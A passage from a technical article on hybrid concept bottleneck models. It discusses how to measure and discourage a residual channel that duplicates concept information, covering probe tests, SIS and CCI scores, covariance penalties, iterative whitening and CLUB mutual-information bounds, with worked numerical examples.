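They conclude that mutual information is the better predictor except for small residuals. On CIFAR-100, with 8 to 32 dimensions, r² is 0.79 to 0.88 for mutual information (estimated with CLUB) and at most 0.13 for correlation. On OAI, mutual information is also the better predictor from two dimensions up. But on CUB, correlation is the better predictor at five of the seven residual sizes, including 8 and 32.

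The high values on CIFAR-100 may also depend heavily on one training method. The comparison covered four methods with three random seeds each, so each line probably rests on about a dozen models. With twelve independent points, an r² below 0.33 would not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The models trained to minimize CLUB did much better than the others with true concepts on CIFAR-100. If they also had much lower CLUB estimates, that group alone could produce a high r², even if the estimate did not track differences among the other models. A builder can use CLUB to compare versions of the same model, but the evidence does not justify using it in place of the random-concept test.

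Probes are easier to interpret. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the concepts from the residual alone and tested on new images. On CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy on the superclass would be 5% if the residual contained only the position, and could reach 100% if it contained the whole class. For most concepts, the lower reference point is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value.

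A linear probe would miss a copy of a concept stored in nonlinear form. Laguna and colleagues, who use probes to edit the activations of ordinary networks, consider both linear and nonlinear ones. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated leakage with several classifiers on synthetic data and got the most reliable estimates from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They studied concept representations, but their finding probably applies to residuals too. The tester should also predict combinations of concepts, since a separate probe for each concept would miss a residual that stores only c₁ XOR c₂.

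A probe can be highly accurate even when the residual does not hold a copy of the concepts. On cleaned CUB, all birds of a species have the same attributes, so any residual that identifies the species also reveals every concept. In the example with wings and tails, a probe could predict the wings from the tail with 90% accuracy. Probe results are more informative on images where the concept predictor is wrong. If a probe trained on true concepts makes the same mistakes as the predictor on those images, the residual also contains the wrong value, which will work against a correction.

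Models that update the residual after a correction need another check. Marcou and colleagues' model predicts a separate covariance matrix for each image and uses it to adjust the residual when a person corrects a concept. They point out that concepts and residual can vary together from image to image even when their covariance within a single image is small. A correlation computed over the whole test set would then be high, but corrections would hardly change the residual.

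Some published leakage scores don't measure the residual. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) defines two such scores and reports that both strongly predict how models behave under correction. The concepts-task leakage score measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, and the interconcept leakage score measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. Both are computed from the concept predictions alone, so a model can get a perfect score by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that an energy-based model scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for the plain bottleneck, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

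### Scores for reliance on the residual

Three other scores reduce the role of the residual, or of the concepts, to a single number.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the name that Debot and Marra give to their measure of reliance on the residual, the share of labels that stay the same when they replace it:

SIS = P(ŷ(c, r) = ŷ(c, r₀)).

The replacement, r₀, in principle follows the distribution of residuals over the training data. For models whose residual is a vector of real numbers, Debot and Marra instead used the average residual, or a learned replacement if they had trained the model with SIS as a penalty. This complicates comparisons, because a penalized model was trained with its replacement, while in other models the average may be a value that the residual never takes.

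SIS needs no labels or concept annotations, so it is easy to monitor after deployment. But it measures agreement rather than correctness, and it doesn't distinguish useful information in the residual from a copy of the concepts, so the ideal CIFAR-100 model would score only 20%. A high score can also be misleading. Suppose 10% of labels are "yes" and the model predicts them perfectly from the residual while ignoring the concepts. If the replacement residual always leads to "no", SIS is 90%, even though correcting the concepts could never change the predicted label.

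Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to say how far a measured SIS may be from the true one. For n independent test examples,

P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Their example gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a measured score of 60% on 1,000 examples, which is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%. For the stated interval, ε = 0.02 and the bound on the error probability is 0.90, which guarantees only 10% confidence. An interval of ±2 points at 95% confidence would take about 4,600 examples.

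The same formula applies to the accuracies in the earlier tests and gives about ±1.8 points for CUB's 5,794 test images. It covers only the random variation from which images are in the test set, so the tester still has to train several models to see how much results vary between runs.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose Concept Channel Importance (CCI), which divides the credit for the model's predictions between concepts and residual. Let v(S) be the reduction in average loss when the label predictor receives the inputs in S, compared with receiving none. The concepts' credit is the average of what they add on their own and what they add to the residual:

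φ_c = ½·[v(c) + v(c, r) − v(r)].

Swapping c and r gives the residual's credit φ_r, and CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_r). Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5, and they use it to choose how often to switch off the residual in training. Since φ_c − φ_r = v(c) − v(r), this threshold requires the concepts alone to reduce the loss more than the residual alone does.

A CCI threshold of 0.5 is right for the example with one concept and one perfect copy, because CCI is above 0.5 exactly when the concept slot has more than half of the weight, which is also when a correction changes the label. With incomplete concepts, the threshold is arbitrary. If the concept in CIFAR-100 were the position and the residual held the superclass, an ideal model without duplication would have a CCI of only 0.35, because the position accounts for log₂ 5 of the log₂ 100 bits needed to identify the class.

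Kalampalikis and colleagues also shuffle the concepts and the residual separately and compare the drops in accuracy, which amounts to the random-concept and random-residual tests. On all their datasets, requiring a larger drop from shuffling the concepts than from shuffling the residual was stricter than requiring a CCI above 0.5.

The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

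the share of the available label information that the concepts contain. To estimate it, they train a small network to guess the residual from the concepts. They then compare the label predictor's performance with the guessed residual and with the real one. If the guess works as well as the original, the score is 1.

The score therefore can't detect duplication, because the network can easily predict a residual that only repeats the concepts. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear label predictor that assigns every concept a weight of zero and relies on a single residual dimension. If the concepts are complete, the score is still 1.

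The table compares these measures on three idealized CIFAR-100 models, where their differences are easiest to see. In one model, the residual holds the position. In the other two, it holds the whole class, and the label predictor either still takes the superclass from the concepts or ignores them. All three models have perfect accuracy before any change. For SIS, one fixed value replaces the residual, and for CCI, values from other images replace the missing input.

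| Measure | Position only | Whole class, concepts used | Whole class, concepts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with random concepts | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with true concepts and random residual | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Probe accuracy for the superclass | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| SIS | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| CCI | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Completeness score | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The completeness score is the same for all three models because it describes the concept set rather than the model. It can help a builder decide whether to include a residual. Only the probe distinguishes the first two models. That difference doesn't matter for concept corrections, because both models take the superclass entirely from the concept slots. It would matter if somebody later retrained the label predictor on the same residual, because the new predictor could start to use the copy.

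## Removing linear correlation between concepts and residual

Removing the linear correlation between concepts and residual during training is the least compute-intensive way to discourage duplication. Zabounidis and colleagues tested a covariance penalty, which adds a term to the loss, and iterative normalization, which inserts a layer that transforms concepts and residual together. Neither needs an additional network, but both can leave nonlinear duplication in place, so some researchers penalize mutual information instead.

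### The covariance penalty

For a batch of b images, let C be the matrix of predicted concepts, with one row per image and one column per concept, and let R be the matching matrix of residual values. Subtract each column's mean. With k concepts and m residual dimensions,

Cov = (1/b) · CᵀR

is a k × m matrix whose entry (i, j) is the covariance between concept i and residual dimension j. The penalty is the sum of all squared entries. Training adds it, multiplied by a weight β, to the label loss and the concept loss. The penalty's gradient should reach only the residual, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the concept predictions worse.

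Zabounidis and colleagues' printed formula differs in two ways, and both are worth changing in an implementation. One is that it does not subtract the means, so each entry is the average of c·r, which equals the covariance plus the product of the two means. Suppose c is 0 or 1 and r = 1 − c. Then c·r is always zero, and so is the penalty, even though r is a copy of the concept with the sign reversed. Subtracting the means gives a covariance of −0.25 for a concept present in half of the images.

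Their sum also includes only entries with i ≠ j. This rule makes sense for the covariance matrix of a single vector, where the entries with i = j are variances, and it probably comes from there. In a concept-by-residual matrix, entry (3, 3) is the covariance between the third concept and the third residual dimension, and it measures duplication as much as any other entry. Leaving it out lets the third residual dimension copy the third concept. With one concept and one residual dimension, the sum is empty. With ten uncorrelated concepts and ten residual dimensions, the residual could copy the whole concept vector without penalty. If the concepts are correlated, the copy of one also covaries with the others, so the sum still penalizes part of the duplication.

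The network can also lower the penalty by shrinking the residual. If it divides a residual dimension by 10 and the label predictor multiplies the corresponding weight by 10, all predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 100. Weight decay discourages this only a little. Dividing each column by its standard deviation fixes this by turning covariances into correlations.

The right value of β depends on the data. A low value lets the residual keep copies of the concepts, while a high value also discourages useful information that correlates with a concept. A builder therefore has to train models with several values and compare them using the random-concept test. Summing the squared entries is better than averaging them, because averaging weakens the penalty on each residual dimension as the residual gets wider.

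Small batches make the penalty noisy. Even if a concept and a residual dimension are independent, their squared correlation in a batch of b images averages 1/(b − 1). With 112 concepts, 64 residual dimensions and batches of 64 images, the penalty would be about 7,168/63 ≈ 114 even without any dependence. If the penalty uses covariances instead of correlations, this noise is proportional to the residual's variance, which further encourages shrinking the residual. One solution is to compute the matrix separately on two halves of the batch and multiply matching entries instead of squaring them. The products of chance correlations then average to zero. Rare concepts remain a problem. On cleaned CUB, some concepts occur in only about 5% of species, so a batch of 64 images contains only about three examples of each.

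### Orthogonal activations and orthogonal weights

Zabounidis and colleagues say their penalty enforces orthogonality. Papers on concept models use "orthogonality" for several constraints, most of which do not prevent the residual from duplicating the concepts.

In the covariance penalty, the orthogonal vectors are the activations of one concept and those of one residual dimension across a batch. Once centred, these vectors are orthogonal exactly when their covariance is zero.

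Orthogonal weights do not generally make a concept and a residual dimension uncorrelated. Suppose a concept c and a residual dimension r are weighted sums of the same image features h, with weights w_c and w_r. Their covariance is w_cᵀΣw_r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Orthogonal weights make this zero only in special cases, such as when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If c is the first feature and r the second, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but c and r correlate as strongly as the two features do.

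*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) uses a loss of this kind on the weights of the layer that outputs the concepts, so that different concepts rely on different feature maps. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) applies one to concept activation vectors, directions in a network's activation space that represent concepts. It warns that weighting the loss too heavily will probably produce orthogonal directions that no longer represent their concepts. Both losses separate concepts from each other, not from a residual.

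Some models represent concepts and residual as two embeddings of the same input and use a loss that pushes them towards orthogonality. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loss in concept bottleneck generative models, which have an "unknown" channel next to the known concepts. The residual can still copy a concept even if the two embeddings are orthogonal for every input. For example, a concept embedding (c, 0) and a residual embedding (0, c) are always orthogonal, but the residual contains the concept exactly. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses an orthogonality loss in models with over 700 concepts and acknowledges that some concept information can remain in the unknown part.

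The concept orthogonal loss of Sheth and Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, compares pairs of images. Let q be the activations of the last layer before the concept predictions. The loss is

(1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|,

where d₁ adds up the cosine similarities of q for pairs of images that agree on a concept, and d₂ does the same for pairs that disagree. Images with the same concept value move together, and images with different values move towards orthogonality. On CUB, label accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.1%. But the label predictor in this model receives only concepts, so there is no residual to separate from them. In a hybrid whose residual comes from the same layer, the loss might even encourage duplication, because it makes concept information more prominent in the features that the residual draws on.

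### What zero covariance guarantees

Even a correctly computed covariance can be zero when the residual fully reveals the concept. Let c be 0 or 1. When c = 0, let r = 0, and when c = 1, let r be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of r is zero for both values of c, so the covariance is zero, yet r² = c. A label predictor with a hidden layer can recover the concept by computing |r| with two ordinary units. Instead of being random, the sign of r could depend on any image detail unrelated to the concept, such as whether the bird faces left or right.

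No linear predictor could recover the concept from this residual. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove a general result of this kind. They say that a representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex. They show that this property is equivalent to two others:

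- The representation has the same mean for every value of the concept.
- Every dimension of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

In the main step of the proof, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing each example's prediction with the average prediction for its concept value cannot increase a convex loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the mean representation for that concept value. If this mean is the same for all concept values, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one.

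If a hybrid has a linear label predictor and its residual has zero covariance with a concept, the residual's contribution to any label score has the same average whether the concept is present or absent. In the earlier example with weights 1 and 3, the copy in the residual supplied three quarters of the difference between "yes" and "no". With zero covariance and a single concept, the entire average difference comes from the weight on the concept slot.

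But the guarantee concerns average scores, while a classifier outputs whichever label scores highest. The earlier example with black wings (C) and black tails (U) shows the difference. Let the residual be

r = U − 0.8·C − 0.1,

which is the tail minus the part that a linear rule can predict from the wings.

| Bird | Share of birds | r |
|---|---|---|
| black wings, black tail | 45% | 0.1 |
| black wings only | 5% | −0.9 |
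| black tail only | 5% | 0.9 |
| neither | 45% | −0.1 |

The mean of r is zero for birds with black wings and for birds without them, so r linearly guards the wing colour. But guessing "black wings" whenever r is positive is still right for 90% of birds. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) study when the output of a linear classifier can leak a guarded concept. They prove that the output cannot leak the concept when both the label and the concept are binary, but they assume a form of guardedness that also rules out predictions from thresholded scores. The residual in the table does not meet that condition. With more than two labels, they show that leakage is possible. Their example has four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and clusters in opposite quadrants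 share a concept value. The concept has zero covariance with both coordinates, but a linear classifier with four outputs can identify the quadrant, which reveals the concept.

The same construction works for CIFAR-100. The 100 classes can be spaced equally around a circle so that the five classes of each superclass form a regular pentagon. Every pentagon is centred on the circle's centre, so this two-dimensional residual has zero covariance with every superclass. A linear layer can still identify all 100 classes from the residual alone if each class's weight vector points to its place on the circle. Correcting concepts would not change such a model's predictions. Real models may have learned something similar, since accuracy with random concepts on CIFAR-100 was 59% both with and without a covariance penalty.

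The residual has similar freedom on cleaned CUB. Each residual dimension has 200 mean values, one per species. Zero covariance with 112 concepts imposes 112 linear conditions on these values, leaving at least 88 degrees of freedom. In principle, that is plenty to encode the species without correlating with any concept.

The guarantee applies to each concept separately, so it does not rule out the earlier example of a residual that stores c₁ XOR c₂. Adding the product of each pair of concepts as a column of C could address this, but 112 concepts would need 6,216 extra columns. The guarantee also applies only to the data on which the covariance is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear guardedness on the data used to fit an eraser does not automatically hold on unseen data.

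Belrose and colleagues also give a formula for removing a concept from a representation with the smallest possible change. The formula whitens the representation, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then reverses the whitening. A builder could apply it to the residual of a trained hybrid model and then retrain the label predictor. But it can remove up to one direction per yes-or-no concept, so with 112 concepts and a 64-dimensional residual, it could erase the residual entirely.

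### Iterative normalization

Whitening is a linear transformation that gives every dimension a variance of 1 and makes all dimensions uncorrelated. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced it to concept-based models. Whitened data stay white after any rotation, so the method rotates the axes until images of each chosen concept have high values on that concept's axis. Replacing one normalization layer with concept whitening changed accuracy on photographs of places by less than one percentage point.

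Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied whitening to concepts and a residual together, in robots that play a game of tag. A concept loss tied each concept to its slot, so they did not need the rotation. The method has four steps:

1. Join the concept and residual activations of each example into one vector, and subtract the batch mean.
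2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors over the batch.
3. Compute the inverse square root Σ^(−1/2).
4. Multiply each vector by this matrix.

This form of whitening is called ZCA. If D contains the eigenvectors of Σ and Λ contains its eigenvalues, then Σ^(−1/2) = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ. The transformation rotates the data onto the eigenvectors, divides each direction by its standard deviation and rotates the data back. The final rotation keeps every output as close as possible to its input, so each concept's slot still mostly represents that concept.

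Computing eigenvectors is slow on graphics processors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, avoid it with Newton's iteration. They first divide Σ by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, to get a matrix Σ_N whose eigenvalues add up to 1. Starting from the identity matrix P₀ = I, they repeat

P_k = ½ (3P_{k−1} − P³_{k−1} Σ_N)

for T steps. The whitening matrix is then approximately P_T divided by the square root of the trace. At test time, the layer uses running averages of the mean and the whitening matrix from training, so a prediction does not depend on which other images are in the batch.

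Take one concept c and one residual dimension r, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.8 for the direction in which c and r rise together and 0.2 for the direction in which they differ. The inverse square root divides the first direction by √1.8 ≈ 1.34 and the second by √0.2 ≈ 0.45. In the original coordinates, the result is

c′ = 1.49c − 0.75r
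r′ = 1.49r − 0.75c.

Newton's iteration approaches this gradually. After division by the trace, which is 2, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. For each eigenvalue λ, the iteration reduces to p ← ½(3p − λp³), starting from p = 1, and the variance in that direction after whitening is λp². After two steps, p is 1.054 and the variance is 1.00 for λ = 0.9, while p is 2.02 and the variance is 0.41 for λ = 0.1. The remaining correlation is (1.00 − 0.41)/(1.00 + 0.41) ≈ 0.42.

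The table shows the result for different numbers of steps. It also gives the remaining correlation for a closer copy and for a pair that starts at a correlation of 0.8 in a 32-dimensional layer whose other 30 dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

| Steps T | c′, starting from 0.8 | Correlation left, from 0.8 | Correlation left, from 0.99 | Correlation left, from 0.8 in 32 dimensions |
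|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71c | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88c − 0.14r | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.09c − 0.34r | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.30c − 0.55r | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.49c − 0.74r | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| full whitening | 1.49c − 0.75r | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With few steps, the method hardly affects close copies of a concept. A close copy differs from the concept only in a direction with very little variance, and each step can stretch a direction by a factor of at most 1.5. An exact copy keeps its correlation of 1 regardless of the number of steps, because no linear transformation can create a difference that is not in the data.

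The method also converges more slowly in wide layers, because dividing by the trace makes every eigenvalue smaller. With 112 concepts and 64 residual dimensions, the same calculation leaves a correlation of 0.80 after two steps and 0.75 after five. These figures are for a single pass with fixed inputs. During training, gradients flow through the whitening layer and change those inputs, so a trained model may end up with more or less correlation. But each pass removes so little correlation that two steps (T = 2), which Zabounidis and colleagues give as an example, may be too few for wide layers.

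More steps can make the output noisier. The whitening matrix depends on the batch, so the same image gets a different output in each batch, and stretching directions with little variance amplifies this noise. When Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier on batches of 256 with T set to 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7, training was least efficient at 0 and 7, and test accuracy was significantly worse at 7. They used T = 5 from then on. The robot policies used T = 2 with batches of 1,600, because more steps tended to make training unstable. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) describes the balance between noise and degree of whitening as difficult to optimize.

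Whitening smaller groups of dimensions reduces the noise, and Huang and colleagues recommend groups of 64. But in a hybrid model, a concept and its copy could end up in different groups, and whitening would then not remove their correlation.

### Where to write a correction

After whitening, each coordinate mixes concept and residual, so a builder has to decide which value a person's correction should replace. That choice depends on where the concept loss applies.

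Suppose the concept loss applies before whitening, so that c is the concept prediction. Replacing c and whitening again changes both outputs, so raising c by 1 raises c′ by 1.49 and lowers r′ by 0.75. Because full whitening is invertible, a linear label predictor on c′ and r′ is equivalent to one on the original c and r. The equivalent predictor can still put most of its weight on an r that closely copies the concept, so whitening does not protect against duplication.

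Writing the correction into c′ instead would be a mistake in this design, because the right value for c′ is 1.49 times the true concept minus 0.75 times the residual, and a person looking at a bird cannot provide that number.

The better design applies the concept loss after whitening. Training then pushes c′ itself to match the concept, while whitening keeps r′ from correlating with c′. Zabounidis and colleagues used this design in their robot policies. For concepts with discrete values, a softmax function turns the whitened scores into probabilities, and a correction overwrites these probabilities with 1 or 0. Whitening removes the residual's correlation with the scores, but some correlation with the probabilities or the true concepts can remain.

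Without a softmax or a similar function, the correction has to match the whitened scale, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a concept present in 5% of images, a perfect predictor would output about 4.4 for "present" and −0.23 for "absent", so a correction of 1 for "present" would be much too weak.

The robot experiments do not show whether whitening keeps a model responsive to concept corrections. In trials with real robots, corrections raised the win rate from 25% to 95% for a policy without a residual, but did not help a policy with a whitened residual. That policy had been trained without the two most important concepts, the opponents' position and orientation, so those concepts could not be corrected.

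### Concepts that correlate naturally

Unlike the covariance penalty, whitening also removes correlations among the concepts. This conflicts with the concept loss when two concepts tend to occur together. If breast colour and underparts colour had a correlation of 0.8, accurate predictions of both would also correlate at about 0.8, but full whitening would reduce that correlation to zero. Applying ZCA whitening to perfect predictions would produce two slots, each with a correlation of 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other.

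Chen and colleagues saw this problem in their original method. They note that complete decorrelation may be too strong for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts. A natural way to apply this to a hybrid is to treat all concepts as one group and the residual as another, and remove only the correlation between the two groups. The covariance penalty is also meant to do this.

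A builder can remove the linear correlation exactly by subtracting from the residual whatever a linear regression on the concepts predicts. This leaves the concept slots unchanged, so a user can still correct a concept by overwriting its slot. The builder must decide whether to repeat the subtraction with the corrected value, and the better choice depends on what the residual contains.

If the residual is a copy of the concept, the builder should not repeat the subtraction after someone corrects the concept. In the earlier label score c + 3r − 2, r is nearly a copy of c, so the regression predicts r ≈ c. The new residual is s = r − c, and the score becomes 4c + 3s − 2. Suppose the concept is present but the model predicts c = 0 and r = 0, so that s = 0. Correcting c to 1 and keeping s at 0 gives a score of +2, which is right. Repeating the subtraction gives s = −1 and a score of −1, the same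 wrong answer as without decorrelation.

The opposite is true if the residual stores a missing factor that correlates with the concept. For the birds, the regression turns a residual that stores the tail colour U into U − 0.8·C − 0.1. A linear label predictor can recover the tail colour by adding back 0.8·C + 0.1 and predicting "black" if the result is above 0.5. If a bird has black wings and a tail that is not black, but the model predicts that the wings are not black, the residual is −0.1 and the predicted tail value is 0, which is right. If a person then corrects the wings and the residual stays the same, the predicted value rises to 0.8 and the label becomes wrong. Correcting the wings makes the label wrong for 10% of the birds with wrongly predicted wings, assuming that such mistakes are equally common whether or not wings and tail match. Repeating the subtraction with the corrected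 wings would change the residual to −0.9 and keep the label right.

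## Penalizing mutual information between concepts and residual

A residual can be uncorrelated with every concept and still contain information about them, for example if its spread depends on a concept but its average does not. A penalty on mutual information also discourages this kind of dependence, but nobody can compute mutual information exactly for the outputs of a network, because it depends on probability densities that change with every training step and training provides only samples from them.

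Hybrid models therefore use an estimate. Zabounidis and colleagues adopted the one that Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) proposed in *CLUB*. The values below are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Why minimization calls for an upper bound

Most neural estimates of mutual information are lower bounds. The best known is MINE, the mutual information neural estimator:

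I(c; r) ≥ E_matched[f(c, r)] − log E_shuffled[exp f(c, r)].

Here f is a network called the critic. E_matched is an average over pairs of a concept vector and the residual of the same image. E_shuffled is an average over pairs in which the residual comes from a random image. The inequality holds for any f, and training f makes the bound tighter.

A lower bound suits maximization, since raising it forces the true value up. In minimization, the encoder (the part of the network that produces the residual) can lower the bound without lowering the mutual information, by changing the residual so that the current critic no longer detects the dependence. If f is constant, the bound is zero even when the residual is a perfect copy of the concepts. Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, reject a lower bound as a penalty for this reason. An upper bound avoids this problem because the true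 value can never exceed the bound.

InfoNCE, another lower bound, scores how well a critic picks the matching residual out of a batch of N. It averages

log [ exp f(cᵢ, rᵢ) / ((1/N) Σⱼ exp f(cᵢ, rⱼ)) ]

over the batch. The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so no term can exceed log N, which is 4.16 nats for a batch of 64. On cleaned CUB, where the attributes almost identify the 200 species, a residual that copied them all would share about log 200 ≈ 5.3 nats with them. InfoNCE would stay near its ceiling while the encoder removed the first nat, so the penalty would hardly reward that progress. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) adds that InfoNCE actually targets a different divergence from mutual information. MINE has no such ceiling, but *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) attributes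 high variance and instability to its exponential term, especially in high dimensions.

### Deriving the bound

Mutual information can be written as

I(c; r) = E_matched[log p(r | c)] − E[log p(r)],

where p(r | c) is the density of the residual among images with concepts c, and p(r) is its density among all images. The second term is the difficult one, because p(r) is itself an average of p(r | c) over all concept vectors. CLUB replaces the logarithm of this average with the average of the logarithms:

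CLUB = E_matched[log p(r | c)] − E_shuffled[log p(r | c)].

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. CLUB therefore never subtracts too much, so it is at least I(c; r). The two are equal only if p(r | c) is the same for every c, which means that concepts and residual are independent.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) under P. If "joint" is the distribution of matched pairs and "product" is the distribution of shuffled pairs, then mutual information is KL(joint‖product), and CLUB exceeds it by KL(product‖joint).

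In practice p(r | c) is unknown, and a network q(r | c) has to stand in for it. Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate is then an upper bound exactly when

KL(joint ‖ q) ≤ KL(product ‖ q),

where q stands for the pair distribution q(r | c)·p(c). In words, q must describe the matched pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones. A q that ignores the concepts gives the same average for both kinds of pairs, so the estimate is zero even if the residual is a perfect copy. Independence still implies an estimate of zero, but an estimate of zero no longer implies independence.

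Later papers don't always state this condition. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) presents the inequality as true for any q. Kashyap, Schuller and Pathirana (2026), in *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech*, write that the bound is tight when q equals the true conditional. Even then, CLUB exceeds the mutual information unless the variables are independent. *LEGO* (2025), which applies CLUB to recommender systems, gives the condition correctly.

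The case for an upper bound is therefore weaker than it looks. With a learned q, CLUB can also fall while the dependence remains, and a perfectly trained MINE critic would give the exact mutual information. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues still favour CLUB. In one, a network splits an image into a part for its content and a part for its source dataset, with a penalty on the mutual information between the two. After training with labels from one set of digits (MNIST), the network reached 93.7% accuracy on another (MNIST-M) with CLUB, and 83% to 88% with three lower bounds. With two other upper bounds it reached only 76%, so being an upper bound is not enough. One of these, the leave-one-out bound, was numerically unstable and failed to train on a harder pair of datasets.

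### The loss for a Gaussian q

The usual choice for q is a normal distribution for each residual dimension d, with a mean μ_d(c) and a variance σ_d²(c) that a small network computes from the concepts. Fitting q by maximum likelihood means minimizing

L_q = average over i of Σ_d [ ½ log σ_d²(cᵢ) + (r_{i,d} − μ_d(cᵢ))² / (2σ_d²(cᵢ)) ].

For the penalty, let s(i) be a randomly chosen image from the same batch. Then

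L_CLUB = average over i of Σ_d [ (r_{s(i),d} − μ_d(cᵢ))² − (r_{i,d} − μ_d(cᵢ))² ] / (2σ_d²(cᵢ)).

The logarithms of the variances cancel, leaving only how much closer an image's own residual is than another image's residual to the value predicted from the first image's concepts.

Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run the encoder on a batch to get concepts cᵢ and residuals rᵢ.
2. Update q to reduce L_q, treating the concepts and residuals as fixed data.
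3. Shuffle the residuals within the batch and compute L_CLUB with the updated q.
4. Update the encoder and the label predictor on the label loss plus the concept loss plus γ·L_CLUB, keeping q fixed.

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. If step 4 also updated q, gradient descent would reduce the penalty by making q worse. As with the covariance penalty, the gradient of L_CLUB should reach only the residual, not the concept predictor.

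Step 3 can use one random partner per image or all N² pairs in the batch. Cheng and colleagues found that using a single partner gives a noisier estimate of mutual information but works slightly better as a penalty. When adapting a classifier from MNIST to MNIST-M, it reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for all pairs.

A builder also has to decide which concept values q receives. Unrounded concept scores can contain information beyond the concept, as in the earlier experiment where the score for "is a 4" helped identify other digits. Penalizing the residual's dependence on such scores would push that information out of the residual, even though it belongs there. Giving q rounded predictions or true concept values avoids this.

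### Worked values for two Gaussian variables

Let c be one concept score and r one residual dimension. Both have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Given c, the residual has mean ρc and variance 1 − ρ². The average squared distance between r and ρc is 1 − ρ² for matched pairs and 1 + ρ² for shuffled pairs. Dividing the difference, 2ρ², by twice the variance gives

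CLUB = ρ² / (1 − ρ²), while the true value is I(c; r) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

| ρ | True mutual information | CLUB with the exact conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 49.3 |

CLUB is about twice the true mutual information when the dependence is weak, and 25 times the true value when the residual nearly copies the concepts. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on near copies, which is useful. But it can also dominate the label loss early in training, when the residual may still copy a lot, so starting with a small γ and raising it gradually is safer.

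These formulas cast doubt on CLUB as a measure of mutual information. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 20-dimensional Gaussian data with true values from 2 to 10 nats and report that it had the lowest bias of the estimators they compared. But at a true value of 10 nats, the exact conditional would give 20 · 1.72 ≈ 34 nats. The learned q, a network with 15 hidden units, must have been far from exact, and its error must have cancelled much of the excess, so a better q would have made the estimate worse. A CLUB value is therefore not an amount of information, and two values are comparable only if both come from the same kind of q with the same amount of training.

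### How a badly fitted q misleads the encoder

The Gaussian example also shows what a badly fitted q does. Suppose q predicts a·c instead of ρ·c and has the best variance for that slope, s² = 1 − 2aρ + a². The estimate becomes aρ/s². With ρ = 0.8 and a true value of 0.51 nats:

| Slope a in q | Variance s² | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (exact) | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
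| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.57 | −0.15 |

The estimate stops being an upper bound when the slope falls below about 0.36, less than half of the correct value.

A negative slope can arise when q lags behind the encoder. If the variances in q don't depend on the concepts and the penalty uses all pairs in the batch, it simplifies to

L_CLUB = Σ_d Cov(r_d, μ_d(c)) / σ_d².

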